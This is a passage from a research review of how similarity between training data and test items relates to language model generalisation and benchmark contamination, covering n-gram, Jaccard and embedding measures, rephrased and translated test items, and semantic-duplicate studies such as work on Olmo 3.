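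The size of the training updates also shrank over the run, so the examples that came first changed the model most. He and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment. In each round, they picked the nearest remaining tuning example for every test example. They then tuned separate models on batches from earlier and later rounds. The early batches generally lowered test loss faster and further than the late ones, which is evidence that nearby data helped, and not only because the model saw it first.

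It is less clear what the nearby examples taught the model. In an experiment on another collection, scores for matching the reference answers rose from about 15 to over 35 after only 160 examples, too few to teach hundreds of skills. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) argues that instruction tuning adds no knowledge or skills, and that a common form that uses fewer computing resources mainly teaches a model how to begin its responses and what style to use. The embeddings included the answers, so the examples counted as "similar" may often have had the same answer format.

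The test tasks may also have closely resembled tasks in the tuning data, because Flan-mini was split into tuning and test tasks at random. He et al. say that the generalisation is not truly zero-shot, and the retitled version of their paper, *The Right Time Matters*, describes it as similarity-based generalisation between individual examples. Their results support a link between similarity and loss, but do not yet show that similarity can predict accuracy for a given prompt. They left the question of whether distance can predict performance on new data to future work.

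### Related tasks in the tuning data

Bigoulaeva and colleagues varied the tasks in the tuning data. They used FLAN's grouping of tasks into clusters such as translation, summarisation and natural language inference, in which a model judges how two texts relate. They did not calculate token overlap or any other distance between texts, so their paper does not group test prompts by similarity to the nearest tuning example.

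They tuned LLaMA-2 13B on four mixtures of tasks and tested it on two inference datasets, MNLI and QNLI. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. MNLI has two test sets, one drawn from the same kinds of text as its training examples (such as fiction or telephone conversations) and one from other kinds. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

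| Tuning data | QNLI | MNLI, same kinds of text | MNLI, other kinds of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation tasks only | 54.3 | 37.6 | 37.1 |
| All clusters except inference | 66.3 | 51.2 | 53.1 |
| The same, plus the other inference dataset | 68.0 | 56.5 | 58.4 |
| The same, plus the target dataset's own training examples | 74.4 | 64.8 | 65.0 |
| (Random guessing) | 50 | 33 | 33 |

Accuracy rises at every step as the tuning tasks get closer to the target, but Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that the trend is not statistically significant, which they attribute to the small number of target tasks. The effect of some steps also varied between runs. Adding MNLI to the tuning data changed accuracy on QNLI by +0.1, −2.7 and +7.6 points in the three runs. The largest gain on QNLI came from adding reading comprehension and other language-understanding tasks to a mixture that had none, even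 though the added tasks did not include inference.

The two MNLI columns are nearly the same in the last row, so once the model was tuned on the task, it did about as well on unfamiliar kinds of text as on familiar ones. A token-overlap analysis might well have scored the familiar kinds higher, because they share more vocabulary with the tuning examples.

A comparison with the untuned model points the same way. Bigoulaeva and colleagues gave the untuned LLaMA-2 13B a few solved examples of each task in its prompt, while the tuned model had to manage without any. From their scores, one can work out how far ahead the tuned model was:

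- On four datasets that were in the tuning data, it led by an average of 25.7 points.
- On three related datasets that were not, it led by 4.8 points.
- On six datasets from outside the tuning clusters, it trailed by 3.1 points, and it was behind on every one of them.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning extends a model's existing abilities in directions set by the tuning tasks but does not create fundamentally new ones. If so, pretraining would account for much of a tuned model's success on prompts that look nothing like its tuning data. They could not search LLaMA-2's pretraining data for the test items because the model's developer has not published that data.

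*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, found that topical similarity was a fairly poor guide to which tuning data would help. It covered 1,070 models tuned from 12 base models of around 7 billion parameters each. Mathematical data helped on mathematical tests and programming data on programming tests. Overall, though, embedding similarity between a tuning dataset and a test predicted improvement less well than perplexity, a measure of how poorly the base model predicts a text. Datasets with lower perplexity tended to help more. The comparison covers whole datasets, so it doesn't rule out a stronger effect of similarity on single prompts.

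Harada and colleagues used only English tuning data, but scores also improved on Japanese and Chinese versions of MMLU. Questions in those languages share hardly any tokens with English examples, so a search by token overlap would not have found usefully similar tuning examples for them.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning carried over to much harder tasks when the tuning prompts were diverse and the example answers included reasoning steps. Fine-tuned models' dependence on familiar prompts may therefore come from uniform tuning data rather than from fine-tuning itself.

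### Unsafe prompts from three collections

Islam and Surdeanu tested a safety filter on the same task with prompts from different sources. The filter is a small classifier, not an instruction-tuned model, but its inputs are the prompts that people send to such models. The table merges their ten intervals of maximum Jaccard similarity into the three ranges they call low, moderate and high. The F1 scores are for their largest filter, averaged over three training runs.

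| Test prompts | Training prompts | Low (below 0.3) | Moderate (0.3 to 0.7) | High (0.7 and above) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | 58.3% | 30.7% | 10.9% | 81.6 |
| AEGIS2.0 | ToxicChat | 88.6% | 11.2% | 0.3% | 78.0 |
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS2.0 | 92.7% | 7.2% | 0.0% | 79.0 |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 99.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 67.5 |
| ToxicChat | AEGIS2.0 | 78.8% | 18.4% | 2.8% | 70.0 |
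| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 78.9% | 19.0% | 2.0% | 61.7 |

Islam and Surdeanu take the low similarity as a sign that these are fair tests of robustness to new prompts. That is reasonable for most of the pairs, but less so when a filter trained on WildGuardMix is tested on AEGIS2.0, because about one test prompt in ten has a near-copy in the training set. Without an F1 for each interval, the effect of those near-copies on the score is unknown.

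The size of the difference in overlap does not predict the size of the difference in F1. The two training sets differ most in overlap on AEGIS2.0, where the F1 scores are only 3.6 points apart, and much less on WildGuardMix, where they are 11.5 points apart.

Part of the problem may be that Jaccard similarity weights every word it counts equally, while the filter relies heavily on a few. In one run with AEGIS2.0 as both training and test data, hiding the word that the filter rated most unsafe in each prompt cut F1 from 87.8 to 66.1. Removing one word from a long prompt would hardly change its Jaccard similarity to other prompts.

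### Facts learned in one direction

Word order can matter as much as the choice of words. A model fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" may fail when a prompt gives B and asks for A, which is known as the reversal curse. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and an existing dataset about invented celebrities.

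A simplified tuning sentence from the dataset would be "Daphne Barrington is the director of A Journey Through Time". The matching test prompt is "The director of A Journey Through Time is", which the model has to complete with a name. All eight tokens of the prompt occur in the tuning sentence, so the overlap is 1.00, and the sentence contains the answer as well. (If the search covered only the words that come before the description, "Daphne Barrington is", the overlap would be 1/8, or 0.13. It therefore matters whether the comparison includes the output that the model learned to produce.)

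The model had to choose between the right name and three wrong ones, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time. It scored about that before tuning and close to zero after. The tuning data also described a second group of celebrities in both orders, so the model had seen their names follow a description. It always assigned a higher probability to those names, regardless of the description in the prompt. This tendency, learned from the tuning data, meant the model gave almost no correct answers at the highest possible overlap, whereas a binned analysis treats high accuracy at high overlap as the sign of memorisation.

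When Lampinen and colleagues put the whole tuning set into the prompt instead of tuning on it, the model reversed the facts with almost perfect accuracy. They also used a language model to write rephrased and reversed versions of the tuning sentences, along with inferences linking those sentences. Adding this text to the tuning set raised accuracy to a similarly high level. In the Barrington example, the maximum overlap was already 1.00 without the extra sentences, so it could not have increased when they were added.

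In a second test, the wrong answer overlaps more with the tuning sentence than the right answer does. One tuning sentence says that "femp are more dangerous than glon". The words are invented so that the model can't know the answer from pretraining. The correct reversal, "glon are less dangerous than femp", shares five of its six tokens with that sentence, while the incorrect "glon are more dangerous than femp" shares all six. Tuning again did worse than putting the facts in the prompt, though by a smaller margin than with the celebrities.

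*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) had a model memorise facts with a special key token, then tuned it on ordinary prompts that expressed the same relation. When the model later memorised new facts with the same token, it assigned high probability to the right answers, even under prompts that had not appeared in tuning.

Tuned models get some reversals right. Lampinen and colleagues built a larger set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, again with invented words, and used wrong answer options that were true of something else in the set. The tuned model did better than chance on reversals, though still worse than with the facts in its prompt. The researchers suggest that other facts helped. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may infer "eagles are a type of bird" partly because it has also learned that eagles have wings, from a sentence that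 shares far fewer words with the test statement.

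## Does high accuracy at low overlap show generalisation?

High accuracy on low-overlap test prompts makes it unlikely that a model is repeating near-copies of the text the researchers searched. The model may still have been trained on the same problems in different words, or in text that nobody searched. Even if the problems are new to it, the model may only be able to solve problems of that kind.

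### A chess test with no close matches

Zhao and colleagues used low overlap to defend a result. Their system turns tutorial videos into a written "tutorialbook", which a language model can consult without further training. They built the book from 48 videos on 12 chess openings and wrote the 110 test questions from 24 other videos on the same openings. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 71.8% of the questions correctly with the book and 57.6% without it.

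The leakage check compared the test questions with questions the system had generated from the training videos, and with chunks of the videos' subtitles. It used four measures: shared pairs of adjacent words, Jaccard similarity and two kinds of cosine similarity. No test question scored 0.8 or more on any measure, which the paper describes as "ruling out trivial lexical leakage".

That conclusion is fair for the generated questions, since none of them repeats a test question almost word for word. It is weaker for the subtitles, because the chunks are so much longer than the questions that a score of 0.8 is nearly impossible. If a chunk of 120 distinct words contained all 40 distinct words of a test question, the Jaccard similarity would be only 0.33, and the cosine similarity with equal word weights would be 0.58.

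The comparison also left out the tutorialbook, which the system had revised to cover the generated questions, and the model's pretraining data. Either could have supplied answers. Testing the same model without the book largely controls for pretraining, as in the comparison by Hartill and colleagues, so the 14-point gain is good evidence that the book helped. It doesn't show whether the model worked out new positions or looked up an explanation that a training video had given in other words.

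### The same problem in different words

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that comparing wording can easily miss a repeated problem. In one of their examples, from the MATH collection of mathematics problems, the test question is "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" and the training question is "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?". The answer to both is 81. Each question has nine tokens and they share five, so the token overlap is 0.56 and the Jaccard similarity is 5/13, or 0.38. That is about the average Jaccard similarity between a chess question and its nearest generated question, so the measure can't rule out reworded duplicates among these pairs.

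As with the questions about France and Spain, two different problems can share more tokens than two versions of the same problem. Yang and colleagues reworded a GSM8K test problem about a woman who sells duck eggs, and the two versions have a token overlap of 0.62. Another GSM8K test problem, about the ages of a boy's father and brother, has an overlap of 0.65 with a training problem that uses different names and numbers. A model that copied the training answer would give 47 instead of the correct 50, but it could reuse the steps. Yang and colleagues leave open whether such pairs should count as contamination.

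They then trained models on altered test items to see how much scores would rise. The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama 2 13B on MMLU and GSM8K, and for CodeLlama 13B on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Test | Before | After training on reworded items | After training on translated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 | 80.9 (Chinese) |
| GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 | not tested |
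| HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 | 48.2 (the language C) |

A search for shared runs of ten words found none of the reworded or translated items in the three MMLU subjects checked. Training made 16 passes over the MMLU items, much more than accidental exposure would involve. The experiment shows that a model can benefit from training on reworded or translated test items, but not how often this happens in practice.

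A translated test question shares almost no wording with the original. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) tuned four small models on English questions plus Arabic translations of none, 10%, 50% or all of the MMLU test items. Accuracy on the English test rose at every step for all four models, from 57.7% to 69.0% for Mistral 7B and from 55.3% to 58.1% for Qwen3 1.7B. A standard contamination check, which looks for unusually confident predictions of the English text, did no better than chance. The models tuned on more Arabic also had more tuning data overall, so recall of the test items may not explain the whole gain. Results were mixed on a second test, in which the prompt includes a passage containing the answer.

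Lowering the cut-off doesn't solve the problem, because the suitable cut-off varies by subject. Yang and colleagues compared the embeddings of MMLU questions within each subject and found that a cut-off of 0.8 could work for abstract algebra but would miss reworded questions in sociology, while 0.4 would flag many algebra questions that are merely similar.

### Text outside the search

*The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) describes two ways that reworded test items can enter the training data by accident. The data may include web pages where people discuss test questions in their own words, or text written by another language model that closely mirrors test items. Yang and colleagues found an example of the second in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 tuning examples generated by an OpenAI model. It contained reworded versions of 21 of the 164 HumanEval problems.

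Developers can search their own pretraining data for test items, but they usually look for shared wording. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a search of all the training data for a family of open models. The search looked for runs of eight tokens from test items and scored each match, and documents that scored 0.85 or more were removed. The paper states that a paraphrased or translated item "will not be found".

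Exposure to test items in pretraining doesn't always raise a score, though. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* describes small models, with up to 344 million parameters, pretrained on web text that included copies of the MATH test set. Scores rose with the number of copies, which the paper attributes to memorisation. But *The Contamination Paradox* cites work by Bordt and others (2025) in which test items had little or no effect on models trained on very large amounts of text for their size. It proposes that memorisation depends on a model's parameter count and on how much memorising the test would reduce its training loss. A few test items among trillions of tokens might therefore make no measurable difference, even though the same items could matter a good deal in a small tuning set.

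### A search by meaning

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the open model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are training items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They also counted more general problems, reasoning that a model that can solve those can solve the test item too. The search covered all the data used to tune the Instruct version and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total.

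One study used embeddings to find the closest training items to each test problem, then had a language model judge the 100 closest from each of five datasets. A second model checked the pairs the first had flagged. The study covered MBPP, a set of short Python tasks for beginners, and 468 problems from the programming competition site CodeForces.

Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. Checking only the closest item lowered the CodeForces figure to 28.4%. Binned similarity analysis also keeps only the nearest training example, so it would have missed most of the affected CodeForces problems.

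They also examined two sets of logic problems. They found no duplicates of MuSR, a set of murder mysteries generated from logical outlines. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic grid puzzles, they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set in data used to tune Olmo 3. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

How alarming the 75.9% is depends on what counts as a duplicate. The instructions for judging CodeForces pairs also accepted a shared key insight, or a training problem that solves a significant part of the test problem. One MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string, while its supposed duplicate asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The same algorithm solves both, but only if the solver notices that each 0 can count as +1 and each 1 as −1. Other MBPP tasks, such as calculating the volume of a sphere,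 are so basic that any large collection of code will contain them. On the other hand, the 75.9% may be an undercount, because the judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which human annotators considered the training problem more general, and the search left out 99% of the pretraining data.

Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 2,350 of the confirmed pairs by how the two problems were related.

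| Training item compared with test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| In another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| In another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| The complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| A more general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| A different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

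Only the first two kinds are likely to share much wording with the test item, and they make up about a quarter of the CodeForces pairs and a fifth of the MBPP pairs.

Most of these pairs would also escape the filters that AI companies use to remove test items from training data. The best single filter, which looks for 50 matching characters, removed 6.5% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. The Olmo team had already filtered its data, so some of the easiest pairs to catch may have been removed before the search. Filters might catch a larger share of pairs in raw data, but researchers who report low overlap have often filtered their data first too.

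### Gains on problems without duplicates

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark into two halves. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on exact copies or semantic duplicates of the problems in one half, then tested it on the original problems in both halves. Language models generated the semantic duplicates, for instance by writing a new mystery around the same logical outline. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied worked solutions.

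They also tuned the model on the non-duplicate training items closest to the benchmark. To see whether any gains carried over, they tested it on a related benchmark as a control: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a range where they tried several kinds of tuning data. Without duplicates there is no seen half, so those rows have a single figure for the benchmark.

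| Benchmark | Tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| | similar non-duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| ZebraLogic | none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
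| | similar non-duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | similar non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the seen and unseen halves, and exact copies helped both equally. Recalling the answers to particular mysteries can't explain the equal gain. The model seems to have learned how to solve mysteries of this design, with help from the worked solutions. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the solutions instead of Opus, accuracy reached only about 82%.

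Spiesberger and colleagues call gains "shallow generalisation" when they extend to a benchmark's other problems but not to related benchmarks. MuSR is their clearest example. Semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Many of the ZebraLogic puzzles treated as unseen were already in Olmo 3's original training data.

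MBPP fits the description poorly. Semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 8.7 points on the seen half and 7.2 on the unseen half, but by 11.7 points on the HumanEval control. The MBPP scores have standard errors of about 3.4 points, so the gain on the unseen half could be due to chance. If the HumanEval gain is real, the model may have become better at writing short Python programs in general. The results for exact copies look more like ordinary memorisation, with a gain of 16.6 points on the seen half and 2.4 on the unseen half.

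Tuning on similar non-duplicates produced no clear gain on any benchmark, and accuracy on ZebraLogic fell by 14 points. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that similarity of topic doesn't explain the gains from duplicates. Their conclusion is reasonable for MBPP but less convincing for MuSR, because the training data contained nothing much like a MuSR mystery. The closest items had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4.

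A better comparison for MuSR would use newly generated mysteries that duplicate no test item. The unseen half comes close to this, since none of its mysteries had a duplicate in the tuning data. Accuracy on that half rose just as much, which suggests that practice on mysteries of the same design mattered more than duplication.

The control benchmarks are also weak, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%. The test may be so hard for the model that its score would stay flat even if it had become somewhat better at solving mysteries. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, so it is a poor measure of skill at logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend a control benchmark that is from the same domain and on which the model already scores well above chance.

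### A more realistic amount of duplication

Tuning a model only on duplicates is an extreme case, so Spiesberger and colleagues also estimated how common duplicates are in real data. Among the 0.1% of training items closest to an MBPP problem, about 40% were duplicates. That is about 4 duplicates of each test problem per 10,000 training examples.

They then fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples. In a second version of the data, they replaced 500 examples with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four per mystery. In a third, they used exact copies instead. The table gives accuracy in percent after ten passes through the data.

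| Model | Half of MuSR | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| | unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| | unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| | unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points in all three models, and each gain was statistically significant. The Qwen models tuned on exact copies answered almost every seen mystery correctly, presumably from memory, and also did better on unseen ones than the models tuned without duplicates.

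The rate of semantic duplicates is realistic for one test problem, but the experiment applied it to 125 problems at once, so one in 20 tuning examples was a murder mystery of the same design. The estimate of that rate also comes from MBPP, whose simple tasks probably have more duplicates than most test problems. MuSR had none in the Olmo data. Olmo 3's gain on unseen mysteries appeared late. After five passes, the model tuned with semantic duplicates scored 56.5% and the one tuned without them scored 57.4%. Part of the later gap arose because the accuracy of the model tuned without duplicates then fell to 51.0%.

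### Stating the range

If generalisation means answering correctly when the answer could not be recalled, the models did generalise to the unseen mysteries. But the results give little reason to expect them to do better on mysteries from another source. A claim that a model generalises therefore needs to include what the model generalises to: reworded versions of the training problems, new problems of the same design, other tests of the same skill, or different tasks. A low overlap score can't distinguish between these, because all of them can involve new wording.

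For the chess system, the 110 questions support a claim of generalisation only to new questions about the same 12 openings. Zhao and colleagues also tested the system in play, which is better evidence of wider generalisation than any similarity score. GPT-5.2 with the tutorial book played GPT-5.2 without it, starting from fixed positions in those openings. After three moves, a chess engine rated the position of the player with the book as better in 69% of games, counting draws as half. After five moves, the figure was 62.5%. The benefit therefore extended from answering multiple-choice questions to choosing moves, but not beyond the openings in the book.

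A narrow range may be enough for some purposes. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that developers could train models on all common tasks, so that users would rarely need anything outside the range. They accept that such models could be useful, but argue that developers should then disclose that test problems resemble the training data. Otherwise, someone with an unusual task could take a high benchmark score as evidence that the model will handle it.

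## Do longer matches or embeddings predict accuracy better?

On some benchmarks, including several on mathematics and programming, the length of the longest matching passage predicts accuracy better than the total amount of matching text. Embedding similarity has generally predicted accuracy less well, and no measure works on every task. Most of the evidence comes from comparing test items with pretraining data instead of tuning examples. The main studies also don't test the plain token-overlap fraction, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

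### Matching runs of tokens

Because token overlap ignores order, researchers who search pretraining data usually look for n-grams instead, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. There are several ways to turn the matches into a score between 0 and 1:

- N-gram matching divides the number of matching n-grams by the number of n-grams in the test item.
- Token matching counts the tokens that belong to at least one matching n-gram and divides by the length of the item.
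- Gap-tolerant matching extends each matching n-gram as far as it will go, allowing a few mismatched tokens on the way, and then counts tokens as token matching does.
- Longest match counts only the tokens in the single longest match, with or without gaps.

With *n* set to 8, a test item of 40 tokens contains 33 eight-token runs (n-grams). If two separate runs match, each in a different training document, n-gram matching gives 2/33, or 0.06, while token matching counts the 16 matched tokens and gives 16/40, or 0.40. If the item instead has one unbroken match of 16 tokens, that match contains nine overlapping runs, so the n-gram score rises to 9/33, or 0.27, but the token score stays at 0.40.

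| Measure | Two separate 8-token matches | One 16-token match | The same, with its ninth token changed | All 40 tokens, in another order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram matching | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Token matching | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Gap-tolerant matching, one gap | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Longest match, no gaps | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Token overlap with nearest document | at least 0.20 | at least 0.40 | at least 0.38 | 1.00 |

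(The gap-tolerant score in the third case counts the changed token as matched.)

N-gram matching, token matching and gap-tolerant matching all combine matches from across the corpus, so a test item made of stock phrases can score highly without resembling any one document. A longest match lies within a single document, which makes it more like a comparison with the nearest training example.

Long matches work poorly for short prompts. "What is the capital of france" has six tokens, so it can't contain an eight-token match even if the training set includes an exact copy. The prompt shares three of its four three-token sequences with the question about Spain and none with "name the french capital city". Requiring longer matches therefore favors the training example with the wrong answer even more.

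### Which matches go with higher scores?

In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) compared the four n-gram measures on 13 benchmarks. They used four Llama 1 models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion, and searched each family's pretraining corpus, which for Pythia is the Pile.

They judged each measure by whether models did better on the items it flagged. An item counts as contaminated if its score is above a threshold, and the estimated performance gain is

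gain = accuracy on all items − accuracy on the unflagged items

Suppose a measure flags 200 of 1,000 items, and the model gets 90% of those right and 60% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 66%, which is a gain of 6 points over its accuracy on the unflagged items. The gain equals the share of items flagged (0.2) times the accuracy gap between the two groups (30 points), so a large gap on a handful of items produces only a small gain. Singh and colleagues divided the gain by its standard error, here √(0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 800) or 1.7 points, and chose the flagging threshold with the highest ratio for each model and benchmark. Their method amounts to a binned analysis with two bins, flagged and unflagged items.

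The table shows for how many of the seven models each measure found a significant gain.

| Benchmark | N-gram | Token | Gap-tolerant | Longest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| HumanEval | 5 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| MBPP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| MATH | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| HellaSwag | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| All 13 benchmarks (91 combinations) | 37 | 36 | 33 | 54 |

Longest match probably did best because it doesn't add up fragments from unrelated documents. Math word problems contain many phrases like "to make every square inch of the", which occur in many texts and don't help with the answer.

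The exceptions were HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, and PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge. The pooled measures gave a somewhat stronger signal on both. Both tests are scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each option, and Singh and colleagues suggest that any fragment of the right answer that appeared in the training data could raise that answer's probability.

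For the 65-billion-parameter Llama, the estimated gain was 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The Pythia models gained less. Matches did not always go with higher accuracy. On COPA and SocialIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, the measures flagged up to about half of the items, but no model did significantly better on the flagged items.

Shorter runs predicted accuracy better than longer ones. On PIQA, 68% of items had a match of eight tokens but only 34% had one of ten, and the large Llama also did better on many of the items that the ten-token search missed. Allowing gaps in the matches made little difference, because it raised most overlap scores without much changing the order of the items.

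An estimated gain means the model did better on the flagged items, but contamination may not be the reason. For multiple-choice tests, the search included the right answer but not the wrong ones. An answer made of common phrases is more likely to match, and a model may favour it because it is common. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational and that trying many measures can favour one that picks out easy items. One GSM8K question asks how many wheels are left after someone assembles 57 cars and 73 motorcycles. Its longest match was little more than "cars and 73 motorcycles". The two larger Llama models answered correctly and the two smaller ones did not. Singh and colleagues think the match probably helped, but it contains neither the answer nor the method, and larger models tend to be better at arithmetic anyway.

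### Similarity between benchmarks and pretraining data

In a small pilot, Singh and colleagues also tried searching by embeddings, but the search missed too many similar texts. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, had already tested embeddings more thoroughly, along with other kinds of similarity. They compared benchmarks with two pretraining corpora, the Pile and C4, and used three types of measure:

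- differences in how often single tokens or pairs of adjacent tokens occur in the benchmark and the corpus
- embedding similarity, including each test item's similarity to the closest document in the entire corpus
- a pretrained model's perplexity on the question or on its right answer

They first tested a case where similarity ought to matter. They took a task of sorting Stack Exchange posts by forum and translated the posts into other languages. Pythia 6.9B, which was trained on the mostly English Pile, did best on the English version, which was also by far the most similar to its training data. As they translated more of each post, accuracy tended to fall gradually.

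The relationship disappeared when Yauney and colleagues compared different tasks. On BIG-bench Lite, they calculated 30 correlations between similarity and score, using six measures of similarity and three models, two of which they tested both with and without solved examples in the prompt. None was significant after they corrected for the number of tests, but with fewer than 20 tasks, a correlation had to reach about 0.7 to be significant. The two strongest, −0.67 and −0.64, were both between Flan-T5 XL's scores and differences in token pairs. As expected, tasks with less familiar token pairs tended to have lower scores. This is weak evidence that word statistics might predict accuracy better than embeddings, whose correlations for the same model ranged from −0.13 to 0.46.

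Within a task, the items that Pythia got right were also not consistently closer to their nearest Pile document than those it got wrong. Yauney and colleagues also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 model on GLUE tasks. Embedding similarity between each test item and its nearest tuning example again did not predict which items the model got right. One reason may be that GLUE includes MNLI, on which Kambhatla and colleagues found opposite effects for matching and mismatched labels.

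The measures differed on which tasks were most similar to the pretraining data. For C4, tasks whose items were closer to their nearest documents tended to score lower on another embedding measure, which compares whole collections of text (a correlation of −0.48, not significant). If a researcher reports only one measure, the conclusion could therefore depend on which one they choose.

Embeddings also don't completely separate meaning from wording. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models' internal embeddings place a sentence closer to its paraphrase or to a distractor that shares more words with it. Both pretrained and instruction-tuned models sometimes place the distractor closer. Switching from token counts to embeddings may therefore reduce the effect of shared words without removing it.

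### A later study that found a strong link

Chung and Kim (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained Llama-type models with 400 million, 1.33 billion and 3.36 billion parameters from scratch on samples of four corpora: FineWeb-Edu, DCLM, C4 and OpenWebText. The samples had 8.5, 26 or 60 billion tokens. They then related scores on ten benchmarks to the word-level cross-entropy between benchmark and corpus,

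*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>test</sub>(*w*) × log *p*<sub>train</sub>(*w*)

where *p*<sub>test</sub>(*w*) and *p*<sub>train</sub>(*w*) are the shares of word *w* in the benchmark and in the corpus. The value is low when the benchmark's frequent words are also frequent in the corpus. If a benchmark contained only "rock" and "river", equally often, a corpus in which each made up 1 word in 1,024 would give 10 (with logarithms to base 2). A corpus in which each made up 1 in 4,096 would give 12.

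The table shows cross-entropy, then score in percent, for the 1.33-billion-parameter model after training on 26 billion tokens. ARC Easy is a set of school science questions.

| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 11.19, 65.9 | 11.55, 63.2 | 11.65, 54.6 |
| MMLU | 11.36, 25.9 | 11.41, 25.0 | 11.52, 23.4 |
| HellaSwag | 11.20, 40.2 | 11.06, 40.8 | 11.04, 41.3 |

On each benchmark, the corpus with the lowest cross-entropy gave the highest score. The same held for the largest model on the eight benchmarks that Chung and Kim plot. The MMLU scores mean little because guessing would give 25%. The HellaSwag differences are small but more informative. C4 came first there and last on the science questions, so FineWeb-Edu can't have done better on science just because it is a better corpus for every purpose.

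The corpora differed in how often the benchmark words occurred. About 99.9% of the words occurred in every corpus, so checking only whether a word was present would barely have distinguished the corpora.

The evidence has limits. With only three corpora, two rankings agree by chance one time in six, and several of the benchmarks cover similar school subjects, so they aren't independent tests. The corpora also differ in more than word frequency, since one that often uses the vocabulary of school science probably also contains more explanations of it. Chung and Kim report that increasing the FineWeb-Edu training data from 8.5 to 26 billion tokens raised the smallest model's ARC Easy score from 57.0% to 62.4% with no change in cross-entropy. They attribute the gain to each benchmark word appearing more often in training, but more data could help in many other ways.

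Word frequencies did not explain scores on BLiMP, a test of grammar. DCLM had the lowest cross-entropy, but the model trained on it scored 61.0%, compared with 80.5% for C4 and 80.9% for FineWeb-Edu. Word frequencies also explained little about scores on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems.

### Why the two studies disagree

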